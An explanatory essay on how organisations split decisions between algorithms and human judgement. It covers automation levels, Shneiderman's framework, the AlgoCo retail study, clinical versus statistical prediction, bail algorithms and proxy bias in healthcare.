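# Human-centred and algorithm-centred design of organisational decisions, and the role of human judgement

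## What does it mean to centre a decision on people or on an algorithm?

Organisations use algorithms to help decide whom to hire, who gets a loan, which patients need a further test and what price to charge. An algorithm here means any fixed or learned procedure that turns data about a case into a score, recommendation or decision, such as a weighted checklist on paper or a language model. An organisation that adopts one must choose how much of each decision will rest on the algorithm's output and how much on human judgement, which means a person's own assessment of the case, including facts and values that the algorithm does not represent.

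Human-centred design builds the decision process around what people need to understand, control and answer for the decision, and uses the algorithm as support. Algorithm-centred design builds the process around the algorithm's output, and people supply data, handle exceptions or carry out the result. Many processes mix the two. The question of what to centre a decision on is older than machine learning, and researchers planning air traffic control took it up in 1951.

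### One thousand applications, handled both ways

Imagine a firm that has 1,000 applications for a job and room for 50 interviews.

In a human-centred version, a recruiter reads and rates each application before she sees the software's score. The software then shows its score and the parts of the application that raised or lowered it, and she can keep or revise her rating. It also removes duplicates, checks that a required licence is still valid, and collects the applications where her rating and its score differ widely so that she can reread them. She picks the 50 and can explain to rejected candidates why they were not chosen. At five minutes per application, the reading takes her about 83 hours, a little over two working weeks.

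In an algorithm-centred version, the software scores all 1,000 applications soon after the closing date. It invites the top 40, rejects 930 and sends the recruiter the 30 whose files it could not process or whose scores fell very close to the cut-off. She spends two and a half hours on those 30 and picks ten. Nobody has read the other 970 applications. To change the result for one rejected candidate, somebody has to reopen the case after a complaint. A manager can also move the cut-off, but that changes the result for everyone near it.

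Both versions could use the same scoring model. They differ in when the recruiter sees a case, what else she can see at that moment, and whose action makes the result final.

### In, on and out of the loop

A reviewer is a person who sees an algorithm's output and may accept, change or reject it. An override is a reviewer's decision to change or reject that output. Designers usually describe the reviewer's position in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must act on each case before the decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With people out of the loop, the system decides and nobody watches individual cases, though someone may audit a batch later.

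In *Doing AI*, Joachim Meyer (2024), an engineer at Tel Aviv University who studies how people use automated advice, similarly distinguishes automatic processes from those in which the algorithm's output informs a human decision-maker. Automatic processes may still have a supervisor who steps in when something abnormal happens. A human decision-maker can contribute meaningfully only if she has access to information besides the algorithm's output.

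That condition shows why knowing whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop is not enough to tell which design an organisation has. Suppose the firm makes its recruiter click "confirm" on each of the 930 rejections, with only a name and a score on the screen. A human is now in the loop for every rejection, but the process is still algorithm-centred because she has nothing to base a judgement on. Meyer similarly asks whether a human has made a credit decision at all when a bank employee decides from a score alone, a question that has legal weight under European data protection law. Conversely, a recruiter who is only on the loop may have considerable control if she can see that the software is rejecting nearly everyone from one training college and can halt the run before the letters go out.

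### Fitts's list and the levels of automation

A group of ten researchers produced the 1951 report, though it carries the name of one of them, the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* recounts that the report surveyed what people could do better than "present-day machines", and vice versa, and produced a list of 11 statements. O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* reproduces several of them. According to these, people are better at storing information for long periods and recalling the relevant parts, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement, while machines are better at responding quickly to control signals, applying great force smoothly, storing information briefly and then erasing it, and reasoning deductively.

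The method that follows from such a list, which specialists call function allocation, is to break a job into functions and give each one to whichever side does it better. In the hiring example, the licence check would go to the software and the covering letter to the recruiter. But the list is dated, because it compares people with the machines of 1951. Inductive reasoning, which the list gives to people, is roughly what a hiring model does when it derives a general rule from the records of past employees. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) note that researchers still cite the list, even though they have proposed numerous other methods since. De Winter and Dodou argue that it qualifies as a theory of function allocation when judged by criteria from the philosophy of science.

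Fitts's list assigns whole functions to either a person or a machine, so it doesn't help decide how much control each should have over a function they share. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) dealt with shared work, the remote control of underwater vehicles with mechanical arms and sensors. Nobody could then build a robot to do such jobs unaided, so the practical question was how much a computer could help. The report described ten levels of automation. Slides from the Ground System Architectures Workshop (GSAW, 2020) describe the lower ones. At level 1, the human performs the entire task. At level 2, the computer offers options, and at level 3 it also suggests one of them. At level 4, the computer selects an action and the human decides whether to go ahead with it. The upper levels lead to a computer that acts on its own.

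Sheridan and Verplank, according to O'Reilly, wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics later complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, though the original report was never meant to provide any. The levels also leave out the order of events. In the hiring example, a recruiter who forms her own view before she sees the score and one who sees the score first can both count as level 3.

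### Shneiderman's two axes

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, makes the more basic objection that a list running from full human control to full automation treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) calls this trade-off unnecessary and replaces the line with two axes, each running from low to high: automation, meaning how much the computer does, and human control, meaning how far people can steer what it does. *Three Fresh Ideas*, a paper he published the same year, presents the framework as part of a "second Copernican Revolution" that puts people, rather than algorithms, at the centre of design thinking. He also wants designers to stop describing computers as teammates and to treat them as powerful tools.

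Shneiderman's example of a pain-relief pump illustrates the two axes of automation and human control. A plain drip that delivers a fixed dose of morphine has little automation and gives the patient little control. A pump that uses software to choose the dose from the time of day and sensor readings of the patient's body is more automated, but the patient still has no say and the sensors cannot measure pain. A hand-held trigger gives the patient control with little automation, and a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses guards against an overdose. Shneiderman prefers a design that keeps the trigger and adds software to work out a suitable dose, an explanation of the limits for the patient, and a hospital control centre that monitors hundreds of pumps.

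He does not recommend high human control and high automation for everything. He accepts full computer control, after very careful testing, for airbags and pacemakers because they have to act faster than a person could. Playing the piano is worth doing for its own sake and needs no automation. He also thinks that either can be excessive. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to switch it off. His example of a safeguard against excessive human control is an ignition lock that stops a drunk driver from starting the car.

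A phone camera supports the claim that human control and automation can both be high at once. The camera sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the user chooses the framing and the moment. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user taps the person's face. This works because the user deals with one picture at a time, can see the error on the screen before taking the picture, and can correct it easily. Shneiderman's own design principles include similar conditions: a continuous display of what matters, quick and reversible actions, and feedback on each action.

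A reviewer with thousands of cases has few of those advantages. In Meyer's example of credit decisions, an algorithm can process thousands of applications an hour, while a person needs several minutes to consider one carefully. If the algorithm processes 3,000 an hour and a person needs five minutes for each, every hour of processing creates 250 hours of reading. The bank can hire 250 reviewers, slow the system to the pace of the reviewers it has, or let them approve cases unread. The screen is also less useful to a loan officer than to a photographer, who can see on it that the bush is in focus, because it doesn't show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

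Shneiderman does consider decisions of this type. He places medical, legal and financial systems in a middle class of "consequential applications", where, in his view, the risk is reduced because an alert decision-maker may have time to reflect, consult colleagues or look further into a recommendation. A high volume of decisions removes that time. He also concedes that users find it hard to stay vigilant when they act less often, and he calls for objective measures of control, which his framework lacks.

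Meyer describes one attempt at such a measure, a model named ResQu (short for responsibility quantification). It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Classifying cases reduces uncertainty, and the model defines a person's responsibility as the proportion of that reduction due to her. It predicts that her share shrinks rapidly once the automation classifies better than she does. On this measure, human involvement would be lowest in the tasks where the case for automation is strongest, whatever controls the designer provides.

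A defender of Shneiderman could reply that the measure captures influence but not control. Someone who accepts the autofocus 99 times out of 100 is still in charge of her camera. This reply is persuasive for the camera, because she looks at all 100 pictures, but much less so for a reviewer who has looked at three files in 100. For high-volume decisions, Shneiderman's combination looks most plausible when people control the process rather than each case, as in the hospital centre that watches hundreds of pumps. They would then set the cut-off, choose the sample they check and be able to halt a batch. The organisation would have to give them these powers, because an interface cannot do so by itself.

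### Dividing the work inside an organisation

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes human-centred AI as an approach that keeps human contributions relevant as automation increases. Its goals include letting people use and develop their skills, and helping them understand how an output came about so that they can influence it. Herrmann says research on the approach has mostly looked at the individual workplace. He argues that good interfaces achieve these goals only if roles, workflows and communication support them, and he calls this keeping the organisation in the loop. He also warns against leaving people with only the marginal tasks. A recruiter who receives only unreadable files would be an example.

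Scholars of organisation design, who study how groups divide work and combine the results, treat a person and an algorithm as a very small organisation. Their typology classifies such pairs in two ways. The person and the algorithm can work in sequence, so that only the last output counts directly, or in parallel, so that both outputs count. They can also do different parts of the decision or the same part. The hiring example can illustrate all four combinations.

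| | Different parts of the decision | The same decision |
|---|---|---|
| **In sequence** | Software checks licences and experience; the recruiter judges the people who pass. | Software rates each whole application; the recruiter then rates it too, and her rating stands. |
| **In parallel** | Software marks a skills test while the recruiter marks a letter; the firm adds the marks. | Software and recruiter each rate the whole application without seeing the other's rating; the firm averages them. |

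Specialisation, the principle behind Fitts's list, covers only the left-hand column. Having a person and an algorithm do the same work would be wasteful for making tables, but it can improve decisions because their errors can cancel out. If neither is clearly better and they tend to make different mistakes, the average of their ratings can be more accurate than either rating alone. In the sequential designs, whoever comes last has the right to decide.

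The arrangement affects what each side can learn later. In the algorithm-centred version of the hiring example, the recruiter sees only the files the software passes to her. She never finds out which of the 930 rejected people would have done well, and the firm has no work records for them to correct the model with. If the firm tracks only whether its hires succeed, it is also hard to tell whether the recruiter or the software needs correcting, because each result reflects both.

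### When the organisation chart limits the algorithm

An algorithm can also put pressure on the jobs around it. The best evidence reviewed here comes from a ten-month field study of an online clothing retailer that the researchers call AlgoCo. Valentine and Hinds (2021, *"Rolling Up the Leaf Node" To New Levels of Analysis*) began observing the company in 2017, when it had almost 2,000 employees, about 100 of them in a central algorithms department. *The Algorithm and the Org Chart* (Valentine, Pratt, Hinds and colleagues, 2024) follows one tool from development to use by the company's fashion buyers. The tool was an optimisation model that recommended which styles to stock and in what quantities. It did not use a language model.

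Before the tool arrived, managers divided the buying until each piece was small enough for one person. In the study's worked example, an order for 500,000 items is divided equally among five teams. The men's team then divides its 100,000 among five buyers, each with 20,000 items and her own performance targets. When plus-size tops became too much work for one buyer, the managers split the job in two, with one buyer for wovens and another for knits and sweaters. Nobody discussed whether the split would change what the firm stocked.

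The data scientists built the tool in a human-centred way. They shadowed the buyers and let them set their own constraints (at least 10% red items, for instance) and choose among the plans. Calculations that had taken weeks in spreadsheets took seconds. The researchers saw little resistance.

But the tool searched for the best plan inside each buyer's segment, and the buyers and data scientists realised that the choice of segments affected its recommendations. The model recommended one inventory when women's clothing was divided into workwear and casualwear, and another when it was divided into tops and bottoms. When they ran it without the divisions in the organisation chart, it predicted better margins, revenue and "keep rate" (the share of customers sent an item who bought it) than the buyers' separate plans combined. Because of those divisions, the buyers had also missed some products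 entirely, such as androgynous styles that belonged to neither the men's nor the women's buyers.

The data scientists proposed to run the model for a whole team at a time. The buyers would edit a joint plan, lose their individual targets and perhaps change roles each season. One team was willing to try. When a researcher returned a year later, the firm had still not fully reorganised the department. The buyers' authority had prevailed in an earlier reorganisation, when the data scientists wanted to divide the women's department by customers' age, the attribute that best predicted keep rate, but the merchandising executives divided it by price.

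The gains reported in *The Algorithm and the Org Chart* are the model's predictions rather than actual sales, and AlgoCo was a single firm already committed to algorithms. The study therefore cannot show that a retailer organised around its model would earn more. It shows that one firm can follow both human-centred and algorithm-centred design at different levels. Buyers were in charge of the decisions on their screens, but in the argument about teams and targets there was pressure to reshape people's jobs around what the model could search.

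### Human choices made before the first case

Algorithm-centred design still involves human judgement. Meyer argues that people make decisions throughout the process, and that organisations leave many of those decisions unspecified.

The earliest choice is whether to use an algorithm for the decision at all. Meyer takes four grounds for making it from older work on function allocation: what the law requires or forbids, whether the person or the algorithm produces the better outcome (statistical rules have a strong record against expert judgement), what each arrangement costs, and what the people involved need to accept it. Managers have to decide how much weight to give each ground.

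Analysts then choose the data's sources, years and regions. They decide whether to leave out holidays or the months of Covid-19 restrictions, which cases count as outliers, and whether to merge occupations into broader categories. Finally, they choose a method and its settings. Meyer's evidence that such choices matter comes from experiments in which many teams analysed the same data. In one, 29 teams tested whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. About two-thirds found a significant effect in the expected direction, and the rest did not. These experiments measured how far competent analysts can diverge, not the effects on applicants, but a team that builds a hiring model makes similar choices.

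Somebody also has to choose a proxy target for the algorithm to predict, which is a measurable outcome that stands in for what the organisation cares about. At AlgoCo the buyers helped to choose it, and keep rate was one option. A hiring firm might train its model on how long past employees stayed or on their supervisors' ratings, and the two models could well rank the same 1,000 people differently. The GSAW slides present the ideal of an optimal mix of human and automatic control, where explicit system objectives define what is optimal, but add the comment "Don't we wish we always had explicit system objectives!" Somebody has to choose the cut-off too, such as the decision in the example above to send 40 people an automatic invitation.

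Algorithm-centred design moves human judgement to an earlier stage, and usually to different people. A recruiter who misreads a letter harms one applicant, while an analyst who drops the wrong two years of data can shift the scores of all 1,000 applicants. The recruiter's power to override does not help much, because she sees single cases and the analyst's choice is not visible in any of them. Even the analyst may not know what difference the choice made. Meyer finds few tools that show what would have happened under other choices, and in most cases the analyst has to change the data or settings and rerun the whole analysis.

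## Why let the algorithm decide?

The main evidence for building a decision around an algorithm is older than machine learning. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using information about a person to make a prediction. With the clinical method, an expert considers the information and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. With the statistical or mechanical method, somebody enters the information into a formula or table and accepts the result. Meehl found about twenty studies that had used both methods to predict the same outcome, such as success in training or a return to crime after parole. The formula did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that by 1965 Meehl knew of only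 one study that favoured the experts, and that a colleague soon disputed that study.

Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) pooled 136 such studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts clearly beat it in 6% to 16%. The experts' experience made little difference, and they did relatively worse when the data included an interview. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* sums up the same literature by calling the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the clinical one.

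In about half of the studies, the formula and the clinicians were about equally accurate. That gives some support to an organisation that wants to keep its experts. But a formula costs much less to run than a panel of clinicians, so equal accuracy is also an argument for the formula.

### Why a crude rule can beat an expert

Dawes showed that the formulas needed very little statistical tuning to outperform human judgement. A linear model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes calls the model "proper" if the weights are the ones that best fit past outcomes, and "improper" if they are chosen any other way, such as by intuition or by making them all equal.

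His best-known example is graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. Faculty rated 111 students on a five-point scale some years after the students applied. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated .19 with those later ratings, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none. A proper model using a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached .38 on students it had not been fitted to. An equally weighted sum of the three predictors reached .48.

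The committee's correlation of .19 was calculated from only 23 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.24 to .56, so this example alone could not establish much. Dawes's argument depends on the same pattern appearing in five studies.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Model of each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Proper model on new cases |
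|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| First-year grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings (Oregon) | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Artificial values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

The "model of each judge" is a linear model that is fitted to the judge's own past ratings and then replaces the judge. It contains no knowledge that the judge lacks, yet it predicted better than the judge in all five studies. The usual explanation was that it kept the judge's policy but removed day-to-day inconsistency. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this by drawing 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only their direction (higher grades always counted in an applicant's favour, for example).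 The random weights did about as well as the judges' own. The judges' useful knowledge therefore seems to have been which facts to look at and whether each should raise or lower the prediction, while their finer sense of how much each fact mattered added little.

Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same predictors tend to rank people similarly. Suppose two uncorrelated predictors, X and Y, are on the same scale, and X should have twice the weight of Y. The correct score is then 2X + Y. If an analyst weights them equally and uses X + Y, the correlation with the correct score is 3 divided by the square root of 10, or about .95. Even if the analyst gets the weights backwards and uses X + 2Y, the correlation is .80. Predictors in applicants' files are often positively correlated, which brings the scores even closer.

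Fitted weights help when there are enough data to estimate them. Dawes puts the requirement at 15 or 20 past cases for each predictor. Fitted weights predicted much better than equal weights in the diagnosis study, which had 861 patients and 11 predictors, but worse in the grades studies, which had 90 students and ten predictors. A small firm with few past hires could therefore use equal weights without training a model.

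Dawes knew of one published exception, which came from bank lending. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios the officers had requested. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of their judgements classified 72% correctly. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg later rescaled the ratios, because some had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models then outperformed the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better.

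Dawes still saw a use for experts, because he thought people were good at noticing and coding information, though bad at combining it. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had coded did. In algorithm-centred design, the experts' role is therefore to supply the inputs.

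He also limited his claim to cases where experts and formulas used "the same codable input variables". In those cases, he said, no study had shown experts to be superior. The loan officers had five ratios and had never met the firms' owners. His claim does not settle whether an expert does better when she knows something the formula leaves out, such as that the person in front of her has just broken a leg.

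### The same case, judged twice

Suppose that two applicants to the firm with 1,000 applications have identical files. Each is one standard deviation above average on a skills test, half a standard deviation above on a rated interview, and half below on experience. The firm invites anyone whose weighted total is above 0.25. The recruiter reads one file on Monday, after a conversation about technical skills, and the other on Friday, after a new hire with little experience has made an expensive mistake.

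| | Applicants' score | Rule's weight | Recruiter's weight, Monday | Recruiter's weight, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills test | +1.0 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Interview | +0.5 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | −0.5 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.33** | **0.60** | **0.00** |

The rule invites both applicants, but the recruiter invites the first and rejects the second. Either set of weights would have been defensible if she had used it all week.

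Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein called this kind of scatter "noise" in their 2021 book of that title, and measured it between colleagues as well as within one person. At an insurance company, they had underwriters set premiums independently for the same made-up but realistic customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, so if one underwriter set a premium of $9,500, another might well set $16,700. Staff who valued claims differed by 43%. The book also describes a study in which 208 American federal judges passed sentence in the same 16 hypothetical cases. There were only three cases in which all the judges agreed on whether to send the defendant to prison.

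The authors use a standard formula from statistics to show why noise matters even if the errors average out:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is how far the average judgement lies from the right answer, and noise is how widely individual judgements scatter around that average. Suppose underwriters price a policy $300 too low on average, with a scatter of $400. Their typical error is the square root of 300² + 400², or $500. A rule that prices the policy $300 too low every time has a typical error of $300, so it is more accurate than the underwriters but equally biased. But a rule that prices it $600 too low every time is less accurate than the underwriters, and it makes the same mistake for every similar customer. Consistency is a strong reason to prefer an algorithm only if its bias is not much larger than that of the people it replaces.

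### Bail in New York City

Most of the older studies were small and took place away from real decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the records of a working court system. Soon after an arrest, a judge in New York City decides whether the defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. This makes the decision unusually suitable for comparing judges with an algorithm, because the law specified what to predict.

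The researchers had data on cases from 2008 to 2013, about 758,000 of which required a release decision. They trained gradient boosted decision trees, a method that builds many small sets of yes-or-no questions, each correcting the errors of those before it. The inputs included the current charge and the criminal record, which the judge could also see, but not race, ethnicity or gender. The researchers then tested the algorithm on cases not used in training.

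Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court. In the researchers' main simulation, the algorithm reduced failures to appear, which they call "crime", by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with the same rate of failures to appear. The researchers report that the results also held for other outcomes, including new arrests.

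These percentages are subject to what statisticians call the selective labels problem. The data show whether released defendants came back to court, but not whether jailed defendants would have, and the algorithm would release some of those who were jailed. One can assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, but the judge may have had reasons for jailing them that the data do not show. If a judge jailed a man for threatening a witness in the courtroom, for example, the algorithm could still classify him as an ordinary low-risk defendant, and the simulation would count his release as a success.

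Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using the differences between judges. Courts assign shifts so that judges see broadly similar mixes of cases, but some judges are much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are all known. The algorithm hypothetically jails the ten of them with the highest predicted risk, leaving 80 free, as under the strict judge. The researchers can then count how many of each 80 failed to appear, without guessing about anyone. In the real data, the algorithm could match the strict judges' reduction in crime while jailing fewer than half as many additional people. The strict judges had drawn their extra detainees from all levels of risk.

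This comparison is more trustworthy than the headline simulation, but it can only test decisions to jail more people, not decisions to release more, because outcomes are known only for defendants whom the lenient judges released. The figure of 41.9% fewer people in jail therefore still depends on the assumption about similar records. The researchers still found gains under more pessimistic versions of that assumption.

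They also trained a second algorithm to predict what the judges would do, and let it make the release decisions. It did better than the judges, as Dawes's models of judges had. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study for practitioners, gives a plausible reason: a defendant's demeanour and other subjective factors can sway a judge from one case to the next.

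A judge might object that she was not only trying to minimise missed court dates, and that she also weighed a defendant's job or children, or knew something that was not in the file. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) examined this objection with the same New York data and a method by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. The method tests whether accurate predictions of risk could explain judges' decisions, assuming they have their own goals and some private information. A judge fails if she releases a riskier group of defendants while jailing a safer one, when she has no reason to value the two groups differently. At least 32% of judges failed in a working version of Rambachan's study, reported in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, and at least 20% failed in the version published in 2024. These results rule out the objection for a sizeable minority of judges, but it could still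 hold for the rest.

According to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, the head of the mayor's criminal justice office also thought that judges were setting bail for people who were statistically likely to return to court. The city acted on this view in 2017, when its pretrial agency gave two research firms the records of more than 1.6 million arrests so they could build a new release tool. Judges kept the final decision, so the city never ran the experiment that Kleinberg and colleagues had simulated.

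Risk tools do not always beat people so clearly. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed 400 online participants short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, was right 65% of the time. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports a repetition of the experiment with nearly the same result. But the algorithms were more accurate than the participants when the researchers stopped telling participants after each case whether they had been right, and also when both the participants and the algorithms had more facts about each defendant. Judges seldom get immediate feedback and usually have detailed files, so these conditions are probably closer to a courtroom than those of the original experiment.

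All the comparisons described so far score both sides on one outcome chosen in advance, such as grades, bankruptcies or missed court dates. Dawes considered the objection that experts might do better on some deeper, more distant outcome, and thought it weak because critics had had 25 years to produce an example. That is a fair reply to the claim that experts predict better, but it does not address the view that the outcome is only a proxy for what the organisation cares about, or that a decision should serve several purposes at once. For example, a lower rate of missed court dates does not show whether it was just to jail a particular man.

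### What an organisation gains

Even when an algorithm and a person are equally accurate, an organisation might prefer the algorithm because it is cheaper and faster. In the hiring example, the recruiter saves about 80 hours of reading by handling only the exceptions. If applications double, so does the saving, but the software's running costs hardly change. An organisation has to pay to build and check a model before using it, so the advantage is greatest for decisions that the organisation makes thousands of times.

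*Moving beyond human-centric organizational designs* (Mortimore, 2024) extends the argument from single decisions to the whole organisation. Mortimore, who works at a US Navy research centre, argues that managers have a "biased view" of organisations, in which people do the work and technology is their tool. He traces this view through more than a century of organisation theory. He thinks it hurts organisations because a system that must wait for a person to use it is limited by that person's attention, memory and working hours. He proposes that firms treat capable systems as "non-human knowledge workers" with their own tasks, such as the first review of job applications, while people keep work such as strategic planning.

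Mortimore's examples are ride-hailing and food-delivery firms, including Uber and Deliveroo, whose systems take in orders and respond to changes faster than a human dispatcher probably could. It is hard to imagine those firms matching every driver with a passenger by hand. His article is an opinion piece, though, and doesn't test its claims. He points out that many companies are disappointed with their returns on AI and suggests that human-centred design may be the reason, but poor data or a badly chosen task could equally be the cause. He also treats the fact that ride-hailing systems have far more information than the drivers as a sign of the systems' power, while a driver might see it as a drawback of the job. *The business case for human-centric organizing* (2025) starts from evidence that people value belonging to an organisation for more than the money, and calls an organisation human-centric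 to the extent that membership is attractive at a given level of pay. If that is right, a firm that saves money on reviewers but makes the remaining jobs duller may have to spend some of the saving on higher wages.

Algorithms are easier to audit than people. An auditor can change one fact in each of last year's job applications, run the hiring model on them again, and count how many results change. The same test doesn't work on a recruiter, who will remember some of the files and may behave better when watched. A written rule also makes disagreements about values explicit. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker and civil liberties groups feared worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what mattered to them, asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those criteria,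 and weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it.

An organisation gets these benefits only if it can inspect the rule. *Psychological AI* points out that COMPAS uses more than 130 variables, which its maker does not disclose. To predict missed court dates, the article recommends selecting a few predictors, fitting a regression and rounding the weights. This method is similar to Dawes's, and a judge could check the resulting score by hand.

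### Language models in the same role

This argument applies less neatly to a language model than to a formula. A language model can read a covering letter without anyone coding it first, which neither Dawes's models nor the bail algorithm could do. But it may rate the same application differently on two runs, or after a small change in the instructions, so a firm that adopts one for its consistency has to measure that consistency first.

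Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested language models in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a field experiment with a recruitment company filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Compared with human interviews, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results from the AI. The transcripts suggest that the AI drew out more information relevant to the job.

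However, human recruiters made the hiring decision in every arm of the experiment. The AI gathered the information and people combined it, the reverse of the division of labour Dawes recommended. The result is good evidence for letting a language model conduct interviews, but it does not show whether the model should also choose whom to hire.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran compared the decisions themselves. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling. The judges were influenced much more by sympathy than by precedent, while GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy. On Meehl's terms, the model looks like the better decision-maker if sympathy is irrelevant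 to the appeal, but an appeal has no later outcome, like a missed court date, that could settle whether it is.

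## Why keep the decision with a person?

Four arguments support leaving a decision with a person, and different evidence bears on each. The person may know something about the case that the algorithm does not. The algorithm may predict the wrong thing. The situation may be so new that past data are a poor guide to it. And the people affected by the decision may have a claim to an explanation, an appeal and a person who is accountable for the result, even if the algorithm is more accurate.

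### The broken leg

Meehl's comparison of experts and formulas started the case for algorithms, but he also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula uses facts about a professor, such as his age and field, to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. We then learn that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now bet against the formula, which gives no weight to broken legs because they are so rare that nobody in its data had one.

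The doctor has private information, meaning facts relevant to a case that the reviewer knows but the algorithm lacks. A recruiter also has private information if she knows that the testing website crashed on the morning an applicant got a low score.

The broken leg is a convincing reason to override a formula because anyone can check it and it all but settles the outcome. Most other reasons are weaker. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula found too many exceptions. They thought clinicians might do better than the formula if they overruled it more sparingly, but said nobody had tested this properly.

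Extra exceptions can make a reviewer less accurate than the formula alone. In a made-up example, a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right. Five of its errors are broken-leg cases, and a reviewer who overrides only those five raises the total to 905. Another reviewer overrides the same five and also 80 cases where something feels wrong to her, but her feeling has no connection with the outcome. Since the formula was right in about 72 of those 80 cases, she corrects eight more errors but creates 72 new ones, and the total falls to 841. Overriding yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the cases she changes. Field studies of overrides can test whether experienced staff manage that.

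Private information is also a weaker reason for human decisions when the same fact keeps coming up. If a training college starts marking more harshly, a recruiter who knows this can adjust for each graduate by hand, but the firm would do better to correct the model once. Jemielniak's *The Optimization Trap* cites an example from Virginia Eubanks's research on automated welfare systems in the United States. An intake system required a fixed address, so it could turn away homeless people who clearly qualified for help. A clerk would have seen the problem at once, but the best remedy was still to change the form, which would help every homeless applicant, including those who never met a sympathetic clerk. However, an organisation with no clerks left may take much longer to discover the problem.

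### Cost in place of need

A person doesn't need private information to criticise an algorithm that accurately predicts the wrong outcome. The standard example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019). American health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients for programmes that gave extra care to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a proxy for how much care they needed.

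The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Cost is a reasonable first guess at how ill someone is, because sick people need more treatment, but here it meant that a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input. At the score where patients qualified for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of the automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

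Jemielniak, a management scholar at Kozminski University in Warsaw, stresses that nothing had malfunctioned. The better the algorithm predicted cost, the more efficiently it reproduced the inequality, and its precise, consistent scores made the problem harder to notice. *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, a response by his colleague Aleksandra Przegalinska in the same journal, argues that the example is a reason to choose better proxies and audit them, not a reason to avoid using algorithms to allocate care.

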